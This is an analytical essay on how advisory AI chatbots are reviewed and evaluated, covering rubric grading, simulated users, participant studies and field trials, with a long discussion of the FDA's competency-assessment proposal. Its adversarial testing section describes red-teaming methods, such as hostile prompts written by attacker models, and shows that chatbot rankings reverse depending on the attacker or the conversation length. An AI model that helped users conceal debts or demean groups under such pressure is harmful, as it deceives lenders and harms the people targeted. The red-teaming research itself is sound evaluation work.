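Physicians who received flawed recommendations on three of the six cases scored 73.3% on diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for physicians who received error-free advice. After adjustment, the difference was 14 points across all six cases. If all the harm came from the three flawed recommendations, the loss on those cases was about 28 points. The training was not enough to prevent this loss, but because every participant had taken it, the trial cannot show whether it helped a little.

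Warnings have a different weakness, because a reader who discounts all AI advice equally will also reject more good advice. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) cites several studies in which labels and fixed reminders that AI had written a text reduced readers' trust. A useful warning would have to mark the particular output that deserves doubt. Chanda and colleagues suggest flagging answers for which the system found only weak sources, and showing whether a source proves the answer or is only about the same subject. *From Text to Trust* (2025) tested a related idea on predictions of income and reoffending, and found that people made more accurate decisions when an algorithm chose which pieces of generated analysis to show them.

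Reviewers could also record their own judgment before seeing the output, which would show whether the output changed it. Colorado's stricter draft option treated such a record as evidence of independence. Every physician in the dermatology study recorded a judgment first, but they still abandoned the right answer in 17 of the 48 decisions where the system was wrong.

### Whether the reviewer improves the result

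In several of these experiments, a person and a system together did no better than the system alone, contrary to the assumption behind human review. GPT-4 outperformed every group of radiologists, and the dermatology physicians with assistance were no more accurate than the assistant. *AI Consilium* (2026) describes two more randomised trials in which doctors working with a model had no automatic advantage over the model alone.

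Suppose a generated recommendation is wrong in 2 of every 100 files. An officer who always follows it is right 98 times. An officer who catches one of the two mistakes but wrongly overrules two good recommendations is right 97 times. As models improve, reviewers have fewer errors to catch and more good recommendations they could wrongly overrule. The models in these experiments are well behind the best available in late 2026, so it has probably become harder for reviewers to improve on the recommendations.

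This is a good argument against making officers second-guess every recommendation, but a weaker one against Colorado's review on request. An applicant who asks for a review can say what the recommendation got wrong, so the reviewer knows where to look. The experiments also didn't involve loan officers. They measured accuracy against known diagnoses, but there is no known correct answer for checking a recommendation to refuse a freelancer.

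### When the user is the only reviewer

A consumer-facing advisor has no separate reviewer, so a mortgage applicant has to judge its recommendation herself. She knows her own circumstances better than any loan officer does, but she probably knows less about mortgages, and the advice rests on facts she supplied. *Patient Cognitive Bias in Large Language Model–Supported Health Consultations* examined a medical version of this problem, using 1,273 exam cases and simulated patients. All six models diagnosed less accurately when the simulated patient showed cognitive biases. Real patients may behave differently, but someone who is certain that a pain is muscular will find it hard to notice that the chatbot agreed too readily.

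As written, US device law is stricter about advice to patients than about advice to doctors. The 2016 exemption covers only recommendations to health care professionals, and the FDA says software that gives recommendations to patients or caregivers meets the definition of a device.

In the Petrie-Flom Center's *Health AI Chatbots are Legally Medical Devices*, Quincy Martin and Alex Peile argue that the FDA should treat ChatGPT Health as a medical device. OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health in January 2026 and lets users upload their health records to it. Under the statute, a product is a device if its maker intends it to diagnose, treat or prevent disease. OpenAI states that ChatGPT Health is not for diagnosis or treatment, but the FDA can infer intent from other evidence, including a product's design and what the maker knows about how customers use it. OpenAI knows that people ask its chatbots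 about their health, and Martin and Peile count the lack of safeguards against self-diagnosis as part of the design. Even one function intended for diagnosis would give the FDA authority.

Marty Makary, the FDA's commissioner when it issued the new guidance, told Fox Business that if something simply provides information, like ChatGPT or Google, "we're not going to outrun that lion" (quoted in MeriTalk's *FDA Issues AI Guidance for Wearables, Decision Support Tools*). He said the agency would not shut down a product over one inaccurate result but would guard against major safety concerns.

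Makary addresses enforcement but doesn't answer the legal argument. A chatbot that reads a user's test results and tells her what they probably mean does more than a search engine that returns a page about the test. But Martin and Peile's reasoning goes too far if missing safeguards are enough to show intent, because a search engine doesn't stop people from diagnosing themselves either. Their case is strongest for a product with "Health" in its name that invites users to upload their records, and much weaker for a general-purpose chatbot.

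Even if they are right, a ruling in their favour would not help the mortgage applicant, because no federal agency has to approve a chatbot before it advises people about home loans.

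## Testing whole conversations and the people who use them

The supplier of a mortgage chatbot could still test it voluntarily, but the tests would lack the clear target, bounded scope and reproducibility that Wang and Barocas find in tests of predictive systems. Evaluators can use rubrics, simulated users, adversarial tests, studies with participants or field trials. These methods measure different things, from the content of one reply to what happens to people afterwards, so a chatbot can do well on one and badly on another. Much of the best evidence about these methods comes from medicine.

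### Rubrics graded by a model

A rubric is a list of criteria that a good reply should meet. If a user asks whether to apply for a mortgage now, an expert might want the reply to ask about missed payments and explain how lenders treat freelance income. A grader, usually another language model, decides whether the reply meets each criterion, and the points add up to a score. Physicians wrote the criteria for HealthBench, OpenAI's set of health conversations.

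The score measures how much of what the experts wanted is in the reply, but it can miss a dangerous statement they didn't anticipate. Farrow, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Rubrics Fail*, tested this with answers that OpenAI's o3 model had written to questions from HealthBench and two similar benchmarks. Another model inserted a single error, such as a wrong dose, into each answer. Twelve clinical reviewers, including doctors and medical students, checked a sample of 117 altered answers, and in 80% of their reviews they judged that the error would change the diagnosis or treatment. Yet the rubric scores often didn't change, and in one example a dose a hundred times too high made no noticeable difference.

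Specific criteria catch more errors. In a separate experiment with 490 pairs of correct and incorrect medical answers, the researchers measured how often the correct answer scored higher, counting ties as half. For the hardest pairs, highly specific rubrics achieved 0.79. Without the criteria that checked particular facts, this fell to 0.66, and the share of ties rose from 3.6% to 39%. A criterion that a reply should "explain the minimum down payment" could reward a reply that gives the wrong percentage, while a criterion that states the correct percentage probably wouldn't. But the expert has to know in advance which facts the chatbot might get wrong. Farrow and colleagues found that extra criteria for known types of error improved detection but also flagged some of the original answers.

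Experts also disagree about whether a reply meets a criterion. Borgohain and Mariathas (2026), in *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, analysed 60,896 judgments by 186 physicians, who disagreed on 22.5% of cases. Physicians agreed with one another between 55% and 75% of the time, and the grading model agreed with them at about the same rate. *MeditronFO* (2026) reports a similar result for a different grader, Google's Gemma 4 31B. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, Gemma's agreement with the physicians was 0.698, and the physicians' agreement with one another was 0.672.

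A supplier could therefore fairly say that its grader agrees with doctors as well as they agree with each other. That is a low standard when doctors disagree so often, and meeting it does not show whether the grader is too lenient. Gemma was more lenient than HealthBench's original grader on the most specific criteria, so *MeditronFO* does not compare its scores with published ones. A supplier that changed graders between two versions of its chatbot could report an improvement that came entirely from the change of grader.

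Differences in strictness between physicians explained very little of the variation in their judgments. Physicians mostly agreed about clearly good and clearly bad replies and split on borderline ones. The odds of a split more than doubled when a case lacked context or had ambiguous wording, but genuine medical uncertainty made no difference. An evaluator could reduce disagreement by adding the missing facts to each case, but a good advisor should notice that they are missing and ask for them. Physicians split most often, in 30% of cases, over criteria about whether the advisor sought context.

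### Simulated users

To test whether a chatbot asks the right follow-up question, an evaluator needs someone to answer it. A second language model can do this cheaply by playing the user, based on a description of a person and what they want. The evaluator can then run thousands of multi-turn conversations in a few hours, but the results show only how the chatbot performs with that simulator.

Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, compared 31 user simulators with 451 people. Both used the same customer-service agent, built on GPT-5.2, for 165 tasks such as changing a flight or returning an order. The agent succeeded 63.6% of the time with people. It succeeded more often with most general-purpose simulators, up to 77.8% of the time.

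The simulators were easier to deal with than people because they tended to give all the relevant details at the start and rarely expressed anger. About 29% of people's messages were short, compared with 1% of GPT-4o's, and 15% were polite, compared with 49% of GPT-4o's. In a mortgage test, a simulated applicant might mention her missed card payment in her first message, so the evaluator would never learn whether the chatbot would have asked about it.

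The choice of simulator also affects the result. In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) changed only the simulator, and the agent's success rate on retail tasks ranged from 67.0% to 75.9%. They then had people in four countries attempt 18 of the tasks, chosen so that the agent's success rate with a simulated user averaged 50%. With US participants it averaged 45.2%, but the differences were much larger on some groups of tasks and went in both directions. On tasks where the agent had always failed with the simulator, it succeeded with 30.8% of the US participants. On tasks where it had succeeded with the simulator 60% of the time, it succeeded with 39.0% of them.

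Part of the first gap may be due to chance. The researchers sorted the tasks using only five simulated runs each, and a task with a true success rate of 30% would fail all five about one time in six. The difference between groups of users is more worrying for anyone testing advice. The agent succeeded with 50.6% of white speakers of Standard American English and 39.4% of Black speakers of African American Vernacular English. An evaluator who used only the simulator would also have misjudged the agent's performance more for the second group, because the simulator's average error was 20.3 percentage points for that group and 11.7 for the first.

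Chatbots that advise on how urgently a patient needs care raise similar problems. *Sense and Sensitivity* (2026) reports that even strong models change their recommendations when patients' wording varies in ways that don't matter clinically. A uniformly polite simulator is unlikely to reveal this. *SIM-UT* (2026) covers health chatbots in Kenya, South Africa and India. Its simulated patients are based on real conversations and were checked by local teams, but the paper acknowledges that real conversations are longer and more varied.

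Using one model in several roles adds another risk. *Beyond Acuity Accuracy* (2026) used GPT-5.2 as the simulated patient, as one of the judges, and as the advisor in one of the tested systems. If a model fails to identify a symptom as dangerous, it may not mention the symptom as the patient, not ask about it as the advisor, and still give full marks as the judge. People also scored the conversations, which is a good check. But one version of the model judge used reference answers that clinicians had derived from another tested system, which could favour that system.

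Asking a simulator to behave more like a person may not be enough. When Zhou and colleagues wrote instructions based on their findings, some of the simulator's habits became more human, but its overall similarity to people fell from 70.9 to 64.6 on their 100-point index. They recommend testing broadly with simulators, then having people complete a smaller set of easy and hard tasks and reporting whether the conclusions hold. They also warn that their results may not extend to clinical conversations, so we don't know how much simulators and people differ in conversations about mortgages.

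People can also judge the outcome differently from an automatic check. In the same experiment, participants said that 70.6% of the conversations the benchmark marked as failures were successful. They said that a third of those it marked as successes were failures or only partly successful. Participants may have been wrong about some of these conversations, since a traveller may not notice that an agent has booked the wrong flight. An evaluator therefore needs both measures.

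### Adversarial tests, longer conversations and changed settings

In adversarial testing, often called red teaming, people or models try to make a system behave badly. A tester might press the mortgage chatbot to help conceal a debt, or to say which nationalities make bad neighbours. The usual measure is the share of attempts that succeed. This shows how well the system resists particular attacks, but not how often ordinary users will get a harmful answer.

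Zollo and colleagues' résumé experiment showed that equally good summaries could lead to unequal interview rates. They also tested how much a chatbot's measured toxicity depends on which model writes the hostile questions. Seven language models each wrote 1,000 hostile questions with a blank for the name of a group. The researchers filled each blank with "women", put the questions to four chatbots, and counted the replies that an automatic classifier scored above a set level of toxicity.

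Across all seven attackers, Llama 3 8B seemed clearly the worst of the four chatbots. But when Mistral 7B wrote the questions, Llama 3 8B appeared to be the best. A developer that had reasonably chosen Mistral as its only attacker could have released the worst chatbot and reported it as the least discriminatory. A developer acting in bad faith could try several attackers and publish the most favourable result. Zollo and colleagues recommend using several attackers together and publishing the code, the prompts and the names of the models.

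In another experiment, the researchers placed zero, one, three or five ordinary exchanges about school mathematics or health before a hostile question, this time about gay people. Gemma 2 2B looked more discriminatory than the larger Gemma 2 9B when the hostile question came first, but the larger model was consistently more discriminatory when ordinary exchanges came before it. A supplier that tested only opening questions would therefore have chosen the model that performed worse in longer conversations.

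These exchanges only roughly imitated a conversation, because they were unrelated to the attack and no user adapted to the replies. The larger model ran at a temperature of 1.2 and the smaller one at 0.8, so the comparison was partly between temperature settings. In the experiment with seven attackers, the prompt explicitly allowed the chatbots to be negative. All the models are small and old. The experiments are good evidence that a ranking can reverse when the test changes, but they don't show much about how today's chatbots treat women or gay people.

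The researchers asked an image generator, Stable Diffusion 3, for pictures of white, Asian, Latina and Black women while raising the guidance scale, which controls how strongly the prompt steers the image. At a setting of 3, a classifier gave the pictures of all four groups similar scores for sexual content. At 7 and above, the pictures of Latina women scored far higher than the others. This doesn't show that raising a text model's temperature makes its advice less fair. But a lender that rents a model can often change the temperature and can always write its own standing instructions, so the developer's test results may not apply to the lender's version.

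### Studies with real participants

A chatbot that gives excellent advice when an evaluator supplies every fact can still fail if real users leave facts out or misunderstand the reply. In a randomised study of this problem, Bean and colleagues had members of the public use chatbots for medical scenarios and compared the results with those of the models working alone.

The same design would work for mortgages. Suppose a chatbot picks the suitable option in 90 of 100 written cases, but people who use it for those cases pick the suitable option in only 60. The chatbot's knowledge can't explain the difference, so the evaluator has to read the conversations to find out whether users omitted facts, the chatbot failed to ask for them, or users ignored good advice. The evaluator also needs a control group of people who choose without the chatbot. If they choose correctly in 65 cases, the chatbot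 has made its users' choices slightly worse, even though it scored 90 on its own.

Takayanagi, Izumi and colleagues (2025), in *Are Generative AI Agents Effective Personalized Financial Advisors?*, studied this kind of failure with 64 participants, 60 after exclusions. Each played an investor described in a written profile, discussed four stocks with an advisor based on Llama 3.1 8B, and ranked the stocks. The researchers compared the rankings with an expert's, using a correlation that is 1 for identical rankings, 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for opposite ones.

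| Advisor | Correlation with the expert's ranking |
|---|---|
| Knew nothing of the investor's preferences | 0.11 |
| Had learned more than half of the preferences correctly | 0.48 |
| Had learned half or fewer correctly | −0.23 |

An advisor that misunderstood its client therefore tended to steer the client towards unsuitable stocks. Participants barely noticed the difference in quality, rating the personalised and unpersonalised advisors about equally on trust, satisfaction and nearly everything else. In a second comparison, they were more willing to use an extroverted advisor than a conscientious one, although their rankings after talking to the extroverted one agreed less with the expert's (0.12 against 0.26).

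The groups were small, the participants were playing roles, and the model was weak even by 2025 standards. Current advisors probably misread preferences less often. But the participants couldn't recognise bad advice, which suggests that people could give an extroverted mortgage chatbot excellent reviews after taking out the wrong loan. That is a strong reason not to use satisfaction ratings as the main measure.

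An average can also hide harm to some users. Ross, So and Lo (2026), in *Breaking Bad Financial Habits*, measured how strongly people believed common financial misconceptions, on a scale from −100 to 100, before and after conversations with a chatbot. When the researchers told the chatbot to correct the misconception, belief fell by about 49 points more than in a control group that did an unrelated task. When they told it only to discuss the misconception, the average change in belief hardly differed from the control group's. But 27.6% of these participants moved at least five points further towards the misconception, compared with 10.8% of the control group.

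The model's inconsistency may be part of the explanation. When the researchers asked GPT-4o several times whether it agreed with common misconceptions, it sometimes did, so a participant could have talked to a chatbot that endorsed the misconception. In another experiment, explanations pitched below the participant's level of financial knowledge corrected beliefs by about 29 points less than those pitched at the right level.

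The corrections were still detectable at least ten days later, but the study measured beliefs, not what people did with their money. The experiment with two sets of instructions matters most for testing, because a supplier could publish excellent results for a chatbot instructed to correct mistakes and then sell one instructed to be an agreeable companion.

### Field trials

A field trial measures what happens when the advisor is in ordinary use, so it avoids role-play and invented cases. The largest recent trial of a staff-facing advisor, reported in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026), enrolled 9,691 patients at 16 clinics in Kenya. The researchers randomly assigned 103 clinical officers, who provide much of the country's primary care, to work with or without AI advice built into the medical records system. They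 randomised officers instead of patients because an officer would carry what they had learned from the AI's advice over to the next patient.

Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients in the AI group and 2.0% in the other. After adjustment for differences between officers and clinics, the odds of failure were 23% lower with AI, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 45% lower to 8% higher, so the trial did not establish a benefit. The AI group's notes were clearly better, and expert reviewers were more likely to find an appropriate diagnosis and treatment plan in them.

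A company that reported only the notes would have called this trial a success, while one that reported only treatment failure might have called the AI useless. *A primer on evaluation methods for large language models in healthcare* (2026) describes this as a trade-off. Researchers can more easily attribute a change in notes to the model, but patients care about their health, which depends on many other things. Similarly, a lender would measure both the accuracy of the loan officer's page and the number of loans that later default.

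The trial also revealed a problem with how officers used the AI's advice, which a test of the model alone would have missed. An expert panel reviewed 1,000 pieces of advice that accompanied the system's most serious alerts and judged only 42 of them unsafe or inappropriate to any degree. But officers fully followed the advice in just 195 cases, and the panel thought their decision to follow it or not was justified in only 284.

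Field trials are poor at detecting rare harms. According to Agweyu and colleagues, detecting modest differences in events such as deaths and hospital admissions could require more than 100,000 patients. Trials are also slow. The researchers enrolled their last patient in July 2025 and published in June 2026. A supplier might have replaced its model more than once in that time. A mortgage trial that waited two years for defaults would take even longer.

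### How many conversations are enough

Suppose a supplier defines a serious failure, such as telling a user to stop paying her mortgage without warning her that she could lose her home. It tests *n* conversations and finds no failures. If the true failure rate is *p* and the conversations are independent, the probability of this result is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest rate that the result leaves plausible, with 95% confidence, is the one that would produce it only 5% of the time:

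(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Since the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3, for small values of *p* this gives

p ≈ 3 / n

To show that the failure rate is below 1 in 1,000, the supplier needs about 3,000 conversations without a failure. In *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (2026), 100 clinic patients completed a conversation with AMIE, Google's diagnostic chatbot. Even if none of those conversations had contained a dangerous error, the upper limit on the error rate would have been about 3%.

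An overall rate can hide a much higher one for some users. If the supplier wants the same assurance for each of 20 topics and 5 groups of users, it has 100 combinations to test separately:

20 × 5 × 3,000 = 300,000

If it spread only 3,000 conversations evenly over the combinations, each would get 30, and the upper limit for each would be about 10%.

Even 300,000 conversations may be too few. If the true failure rate were 1 in 1,000 in every combination, about five of the 100 combinations would still show no failures by chance. To be 95% confident about all 100 at once, the supplier would need roughly 7,600 conversations for each, or 760,000 in total. A very good chatbot, with a true failure rate of 1 in 10,000, could also fail the test, because it would have at least one failure in about 26 of the 100 combinations. If the supplier allows one failure per combination, it needs about 4,750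 conversations for each to support the same limit of 1 in 1,000 for each combination separately.

The calculation also depends on several assumptions:

- **The conversations are independent.** If a supplier runs 30 simulated users 100 times each, and each one always gets the same result, it has learned no more than it would from 30 conversations.
- **The test resembles real use.** The 3/n limit covers chance in sampling, but not differences between simulators and people. In the experiment by Zhou and colleagues, the agent failed 36% of the time with people and 22% with the most favourable simulators.
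- **The grader catches every failure.** If it misses one in five, the supplier needs 3,750 conversations per combination instead of 3,000.
- **Everyone agrees on what a failure is.** In the Kenyan tests that *SIM-UT* describes, a chatbot sent a case of vaginal bleeding to a clinician for review instead of to emergency care. The evaluators scored this as one level too low, while the clinical lead called it a miss.
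- **The system stays the same.** If the supplier changes the model or its instructions, the limit applies only to the old version.

The last assumption is expensive to satisfy, because a supplier that updated its chatbot every month and repeated the full test would need 3.6 million conversations a year. This is affordable with simulated users. The model in the Kenyan trial cost about 4 US cents per patient, and at that price the advisor's side of one test of 300,000 conversations would cost $12,000, plus charges for the simulator and the grader. Paying people the £10 an hour that Takayanagi and colleagues paid would cost £1 million for every version, if each conversation lasted 20 minutes.

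A supplier can reduce the number by being strict only where failures are serious. If 5 of the 20 topics need a limit of 1 in 1,000 and the other 15 need only 1 in 100, the total falls from 300,000 to 97,500. The supplier could also combine groups that it assumes have similar failure rates, but the findings on dialect show why it should check this assumption first. After a small update, it could run the old and new versions on the same cases and have people examine the replies that differ. This would find many new problems with little effort, but would not show that the new version meets the 1 in 1,000 limit.

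### What an evaluation report should state

A report that a chatbot "passed 99% of safety tests" is nearly useless without details. It should include at least the six items in this table, which is filled in for an imaginary test of the mortgage chatbot.

| Item | Example entry |
|---|---|
| Model version | The exact version, the test dates, the temperature, and whether the chatbot could use memories of earlier conversations |
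| Instructions | The full standing instructions and any documents or tools the chatbot could use |
| User population | 3,000 simulated users and 400 US adults planning to buy a home, with the source of the simulated profiles and separate results by age and dialect |
| Conversation length | A median of 8 user messages and a range of 2 to 30, with separate results for short and long conversations |
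| Grading method | The definition of a failure, the rubric, the grading model, its agreement with three mortgage advisers, and the share of planted errors it caught |
| Error bounds | No serious failures in 3,000 independent simulated conversations (upper limit 0.1%) and none in 400 with people (upper limit 0.75%) |

The last row keeps the two limits separate because the first applies only to simulated users. If a supplier combined the results and reported "no failures in 3,400 conversations", the limit would be lower, but nearly all the evidence for it would come from a model simulating the customer.

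Suppliers may object that publishing their instructions would help competitors and attackers. They could instead give the full text to an independent examiner and publish a summary, as long as the examiner confirms that the chatbot on sale uses the same instructions as the one tested.

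## Competency assessment and monitoring after release

Nobody has to approve a mortgage chatbot before its release, so its supplier can decide whether to write such a report. By contrast, the FDA can demand evidence that a medical device is safe and effective before it goes on sale. The agency's discussion paper of 18 August 2026, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, describes how it might assess devices built on generative models and includes 26 questions for the public. The paper's central idea is competency assessment, which means judging a system by a sample of its abilities, as medical boards examine doctors, instead of testing every possible input.

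The FDA's discussion paper is neither draft nor final guidance. The FDA states that it is not proposing a policy change or telling companies what evidence to submit, and it leaves open whether current law would allow the approaches it describes. Covington notes in *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) that the FDA published a similar paper on AI devices in 2019 and issued its key guidance years later.

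Hall Render's *FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Oversight* (2026) explains that the paper also covers only software that meets the legal definition of a medical device. The paper doesn't help companies determine whether theirs qualifies. A chatbot sold to advise patients about chest pain almost certainly does, because the exemption for decision support covers only recommendations to professionals. The dispute over ChatGPT Health remains open.

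### The two axes of risk

The FDA starts from the view that methods developed for software with "bounded inputs and fixed outputs" may not suit generative devices, according to DHInsights' *FDA floats “board exam” model for regulating GenAI medical devices* (2026). The agency would decide how much testing a device needs by placing each function on a two-axis grid. Innolitics, a consultancy that prepares FDA submissions, gives the fullest account of the grid in *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026).

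One axis measures how independently the software acts. It may only give information (such as a cardiovascular risk score), direct an action (such as urging someone to seek emergency care), act under a clinician's supervision, or act entirely on its own. The other axis measures the consequences of relying on a wrong output, from limited to severe. Suggesting hydrocortisone for poison ivy is low on the grid. Prescribing antibiotics for a confirmed strep infection without supervision is riskier, and starting clot-dissolving treatment for a stroke without supervision is riskier still.

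Suppose a company builds a chatbot on a rented general-purpose model to advise people about chest pain. A 58-year-old man writes that his chest has felt tight since he carried some boxes upstairs. The chatbot asks two questions, tells him he has probably strained a muscle, and suggests rest. If he is having a heart attack, this advice could kill him, so the function belongs near the severe end of the consequences axis. The advice also directs an action, even though the chatbot only produces text. The FDA uses advice on whether to go to hospital with chest pain as an example of high risk.

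The company could not lower the rating by adding "talk to your doctor", because the FDA would judge how directive a reply is by its substance. The law firm Crowell, in *FDA Seeks Input for Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices*, warns that the FDA could apply this test even to a product marketed as purely informational. Colorado's exclusion for chatbots, by contrast, depends partly on what the supplier's usage policy prohibits. The FDA might also rate advice to patients as riskier than the same advice to clinicians, because patients are less able to spot a mistake. It would also assess whole conversations, since a chat that begins with general information can end with instructions to the user.

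*Regulating a Moving Target* (Lenz, 2026) compares the grid to the usual method for assessing device risk, which combines the probability of harm with its severity. Less supervision makes it more likely that an error will reach a patient. But the FDA has not said how much evidence each part of the grid would require, or how the grid relates to the three existing legal classes of device, as Covington points out. The chest-pain company therefore knows that it would need more evidence than the maker of a poison-ivy chatbot, but not how much more.

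### Benchmarking the chest-pain chatbot

The company would start with benchmarking, which means running the chatbot on large sets of test cases without real patients. The FDA lists ten abilities that it might want companies to test, depending on the device. The examples in the right-hand column are invented.

| Ability | A possible test of the chest-pain chatbot |
|---|---|
| Recognising danger | The user mentions pain in his arm only in his fourth message. Count the messages before the chatbot tells him to call an ambulance. |
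| Staying within its role | Beg it to agree that the pain is nothing. Also check that it doesn't refuse reasonable questions. |
| Expressing uncertainty | Describe symptoms with several possible causes and check that it doesn't sound sure of one. |
| Clinical knowledge | Compare its advice with current guidelines, including for pregnant users. |
| Gathering information | Leave out the user's diabetes and see whether it asks about other conditions. |
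| Handling numbers | Enter an impossible blood pressure, such as 80 over 120. |
| Communication | Ask people who struggle with medical terms what they would do after reading the advice. |
| Consistency | Run the same case 50 times, then reword it. |
| Performance across groups | Describe the same symptoms in different dialects. |
| Acting through other software | If it can call an ambulance, make the call fail and see whether it notices. |

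The company would have to test the finished chatbot with its own instructions and settings, not just the underlying model. It would choose its methods and pass marks in advance. The graders would have to be independent of both the company and the model's developer, and the FDA would apply the same condition to a language model used as a grader.

The last row covers agents, for which the FDA has not outlined a separate scheme. The FDA suggests testing whether they plan safely, detect tool failures, and stop for human approval before doing something irreversible. But waiting for approval can sometimes be more dangerous than acting. If the man stops replying because he has collapsed, he could die while the chatbot waits for a person to approve the ambulance.

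### Clinical confirmation

Benchmarks may not show how a device performs in real use, so the FDA would add clinical confirmation. It describes five approaches, in order of increasing rigour and exposure of patients. For the chest-pain chatbot, they might work like this:

1. **Retrospective evaluation.** The company runs the chatbot on messages that patients once sent to a nurse advice line and compares its advice with what happened to them.
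2. **Shadow deployment.** The chatbot drafts replies to new messages, but nurses answer the patients without seeing its drafts.
3. **Standardised patients.** Trained actors describe symptoms and answer the chatbot's questions.
4. **Clinician adjudication.** Doctors judge the chatbot's advice in real cases, sometimes without knowing where the advice came from.
5. **A prospective study.** Patients use the chatbot, and researchers record what they do and how they fare, sometimes in a randomised trial.

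The first two approaches are limited when the device holds a conversation. If the chatbot asks whether the pain spreads to the arm and the nurse never asked, the old record contains no answer. Actors can answer, but only a prospective study shows whether a frightened person follows the advice. The FDA says that it might not require such a study for every device, but a chatbot that could tell someone having a heart attack to go to bed seems a strong candidate for one.

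The company also needs a standard to compare the results with. The FDA suggests a panel of qualified clinicians or "a median clinician in practice". Suppose 10,000 people use the chatbot and 300 of them need emergency care. It sends 285 of the 300 to hospital, along with 1,940 of the other 9,700. A median clinician would have sent 291 of the 300 and 2,910 of the others, catching six more emergencies but causing 970 more unnecessary visits.

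Neither is clearly better. The FDA would count unnecessary referrals as a harm too, so a chatbot that sent everybody to hospital would not pass, but someone has to decide how many unnecessary visits to accept for each additional emergency caught. Lenz objects that the FDA doesn't discuss how companies should work out the requirements that would determine their pass marks, and argues that they should do this before choosing tests. She also notes that benchmarking and clinical confirmation are essentially what device makers already call verification and validation.

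A clinician may be the wrong comparison for some users. A chatbot slightly worse than a clinician might still help someone who can't afford to see a doctor and would otherwise have had no advice, but it could harm someone who would have called a nurse.

### How far the comparison with doctors holds

The case for competency assessment rests on an analogy with how doctors qualify:

1. Nobody can test a doctor on every case that she will meet in her career.
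2. Examiners therefore test a sample, and doctors who do well on the sample usually cope with other cases.
3. New doctors then work under supervision, which exposes weaknesses that exams miss, and boards reassess them later.
4. A generative device also meets more cases than anyone can test.
5. A regulator can therefore judge it by sampled tests, supervised use and reassessment.

The conclusion follows only if a model's results on the sample predict its other results about as well as a doctor's do, and there are good reasons to doubt this. An early version of ChatGPT reached a passing score on the US medical licensing exam in 2023, but a medical student who passes has also spent years around patients. Examiners can leave much of what students learn in those years untested because nearly every candidate has learned it. A model might answer every exam question about heart attacks correctly and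 still agree with a nervous man that he only has indigestion.

The FDA's list partly addresses this because it includes separate tests of consistency, follow-up questions and resistance to pleading, so evaluators don't have to infer these from medical knowledge. But evaluators must still think of each ability that a model might lack. Similarly, the rubrics that Farrow and colleagues studied missed errors that their writers had not anticipated. Supervised use is therefore more important for a model than for a doctor.

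The model may also have seen the questions. Suppose an exam has 1,000 cases, and 300 of them were in the model's training data with their answers. The model gets all 300 right, and 70% of the remaining 700:

300 + 0.7 × 700 = 790

A model that saw some of the exam questions during training could score 79% and pass an exam with a pass mark of 75%, although its real ability is 70%. The FDA recognises this problem with public benchmarks. It also recognises that models may already score too close to the maximum for the test to distinguish them, and that the cases may not represent real patients. Examiners could write new cases and keep them secret, as medical boards do. They would also need to replace the cases regularly, because a company that takes the same exam many times can tune its product to the results even if it never sees the questions.

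A competency assessment can go out of date faster for a model than for a doctor, because a supplier can replace the model overnight. If the company that sells the chest-pain chatbot rents the model from someone else, it may not know about the change. The FDA asks how companies should detect and respond to such changes, for example through contracts and technical controls. A company can also submit a predetermined change control plan, which describes the changes it expects to make and how it will test them. Models are also easier to retest than doctors, since a company can run thousands of cases on a new version before any patient uses it.

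Another solution is to limit what the model does. In December 2025 the FDA cleared a device from UpDoc that, according to Innolitics, holds a conversation but follows a fixed protocol internally. This design may be why MedTech Dive could still report that no device on the market used generative AI "in a regulated way". A chest-pain chatbot built like this would use the model to understand the man's answers and fixed rules to decide whether he should go to hospital. Examiners could test the rules completely, though the model might still misunderstand what he wrote.

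### What commenters told the FDA

The FDA accepted comments until 19 October. It received more than 500, and their advice differed widely, according to *GenAI*, a report by the regulatory professionals' society RAPS.

Groups representing doctors and hospitals want developers to be responsible for safety and performance, arguing that the makers of these tools are best equipped to evaluate them (Vaidya, 2026, *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices*). Their position is reasonable given the experiments on human review, which suggest that doctors often miss a model's mistakes.

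The U.S. Chamber of Commerce accepts the two axes but wants objective criteria for placing a device on them. It warns in *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) that sharp lines between categories would encourage companies to design around the lines instead of reducing risk. The chest-pain company might, for instance, change "go to hospital now" to "people with these symptoms often go to hospital". The product could then look less directive but be more dangerous.

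The Chamber also objects to the word "competency", because it suggests general or human-like ability, and asks for tests of specific tasks instead. The disagreement is smaller than it sounds, because the Chamber's list of tasks and the FDA's list both include gathering information from patients and recognising when to escalate. The objection would matter more if a company wanted to use a good general score as evidence of ability on an untested task.

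The Chamber argues more convincingly that a function shouldn't count as riskier just because a patient uses it. A tool that prepares questions for a doctor's appointment is less dangerous than one that tells the patient to change a dose today. But by that reasoning, the chest-pain chatbot still belongs near the top of the grid, because no qualified person reads its advice before the man acts on it.

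Some lawyers question whether the FDA has authority over devices that can do a doctor's job, according to Law360's *FDA 'Competency' Take On AI Regs Sparks Legal Concerns*. States license doctors, and the FDA does not regulate the practice of medicine. RAPS reported that members of an FDA advisory panel had already disagreed about whether the agency, the manufacturers or the health systems using generative devices should be accountable for them. Comparing the tests to an exam for doctors needlessly makes this problem worse, because the FDA already decides whether software works for its intended use and could require nearly all the same tests without the analogy.

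### Monitoring after release

The FDA is also considering whether to accept more uncertainty before release if companies monitor their devices more closely afterwards. Monitoring real use reveals problems that no test anticipated, but users bear the risk. Suppose the chest-pain chatbot has 100,000 conversations a month and gives dangerous advice in 1 of every 1,000. If the company takes two months to notice, 200 people will have received that advice.

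The National Health Council, a patient group, has told the FDA that any flexibility before release must come with strong monitoring afterward. Lenz doubts that the agency will exchange one for the other, since its existing guidance already allows something similar and the agency has been reluctant to use that guidance. The exchange seems sensible for the poison-ivy chatbot, but it looks unwise for the chest-pain chatbot until a prospective study has at least ruled out common failures.

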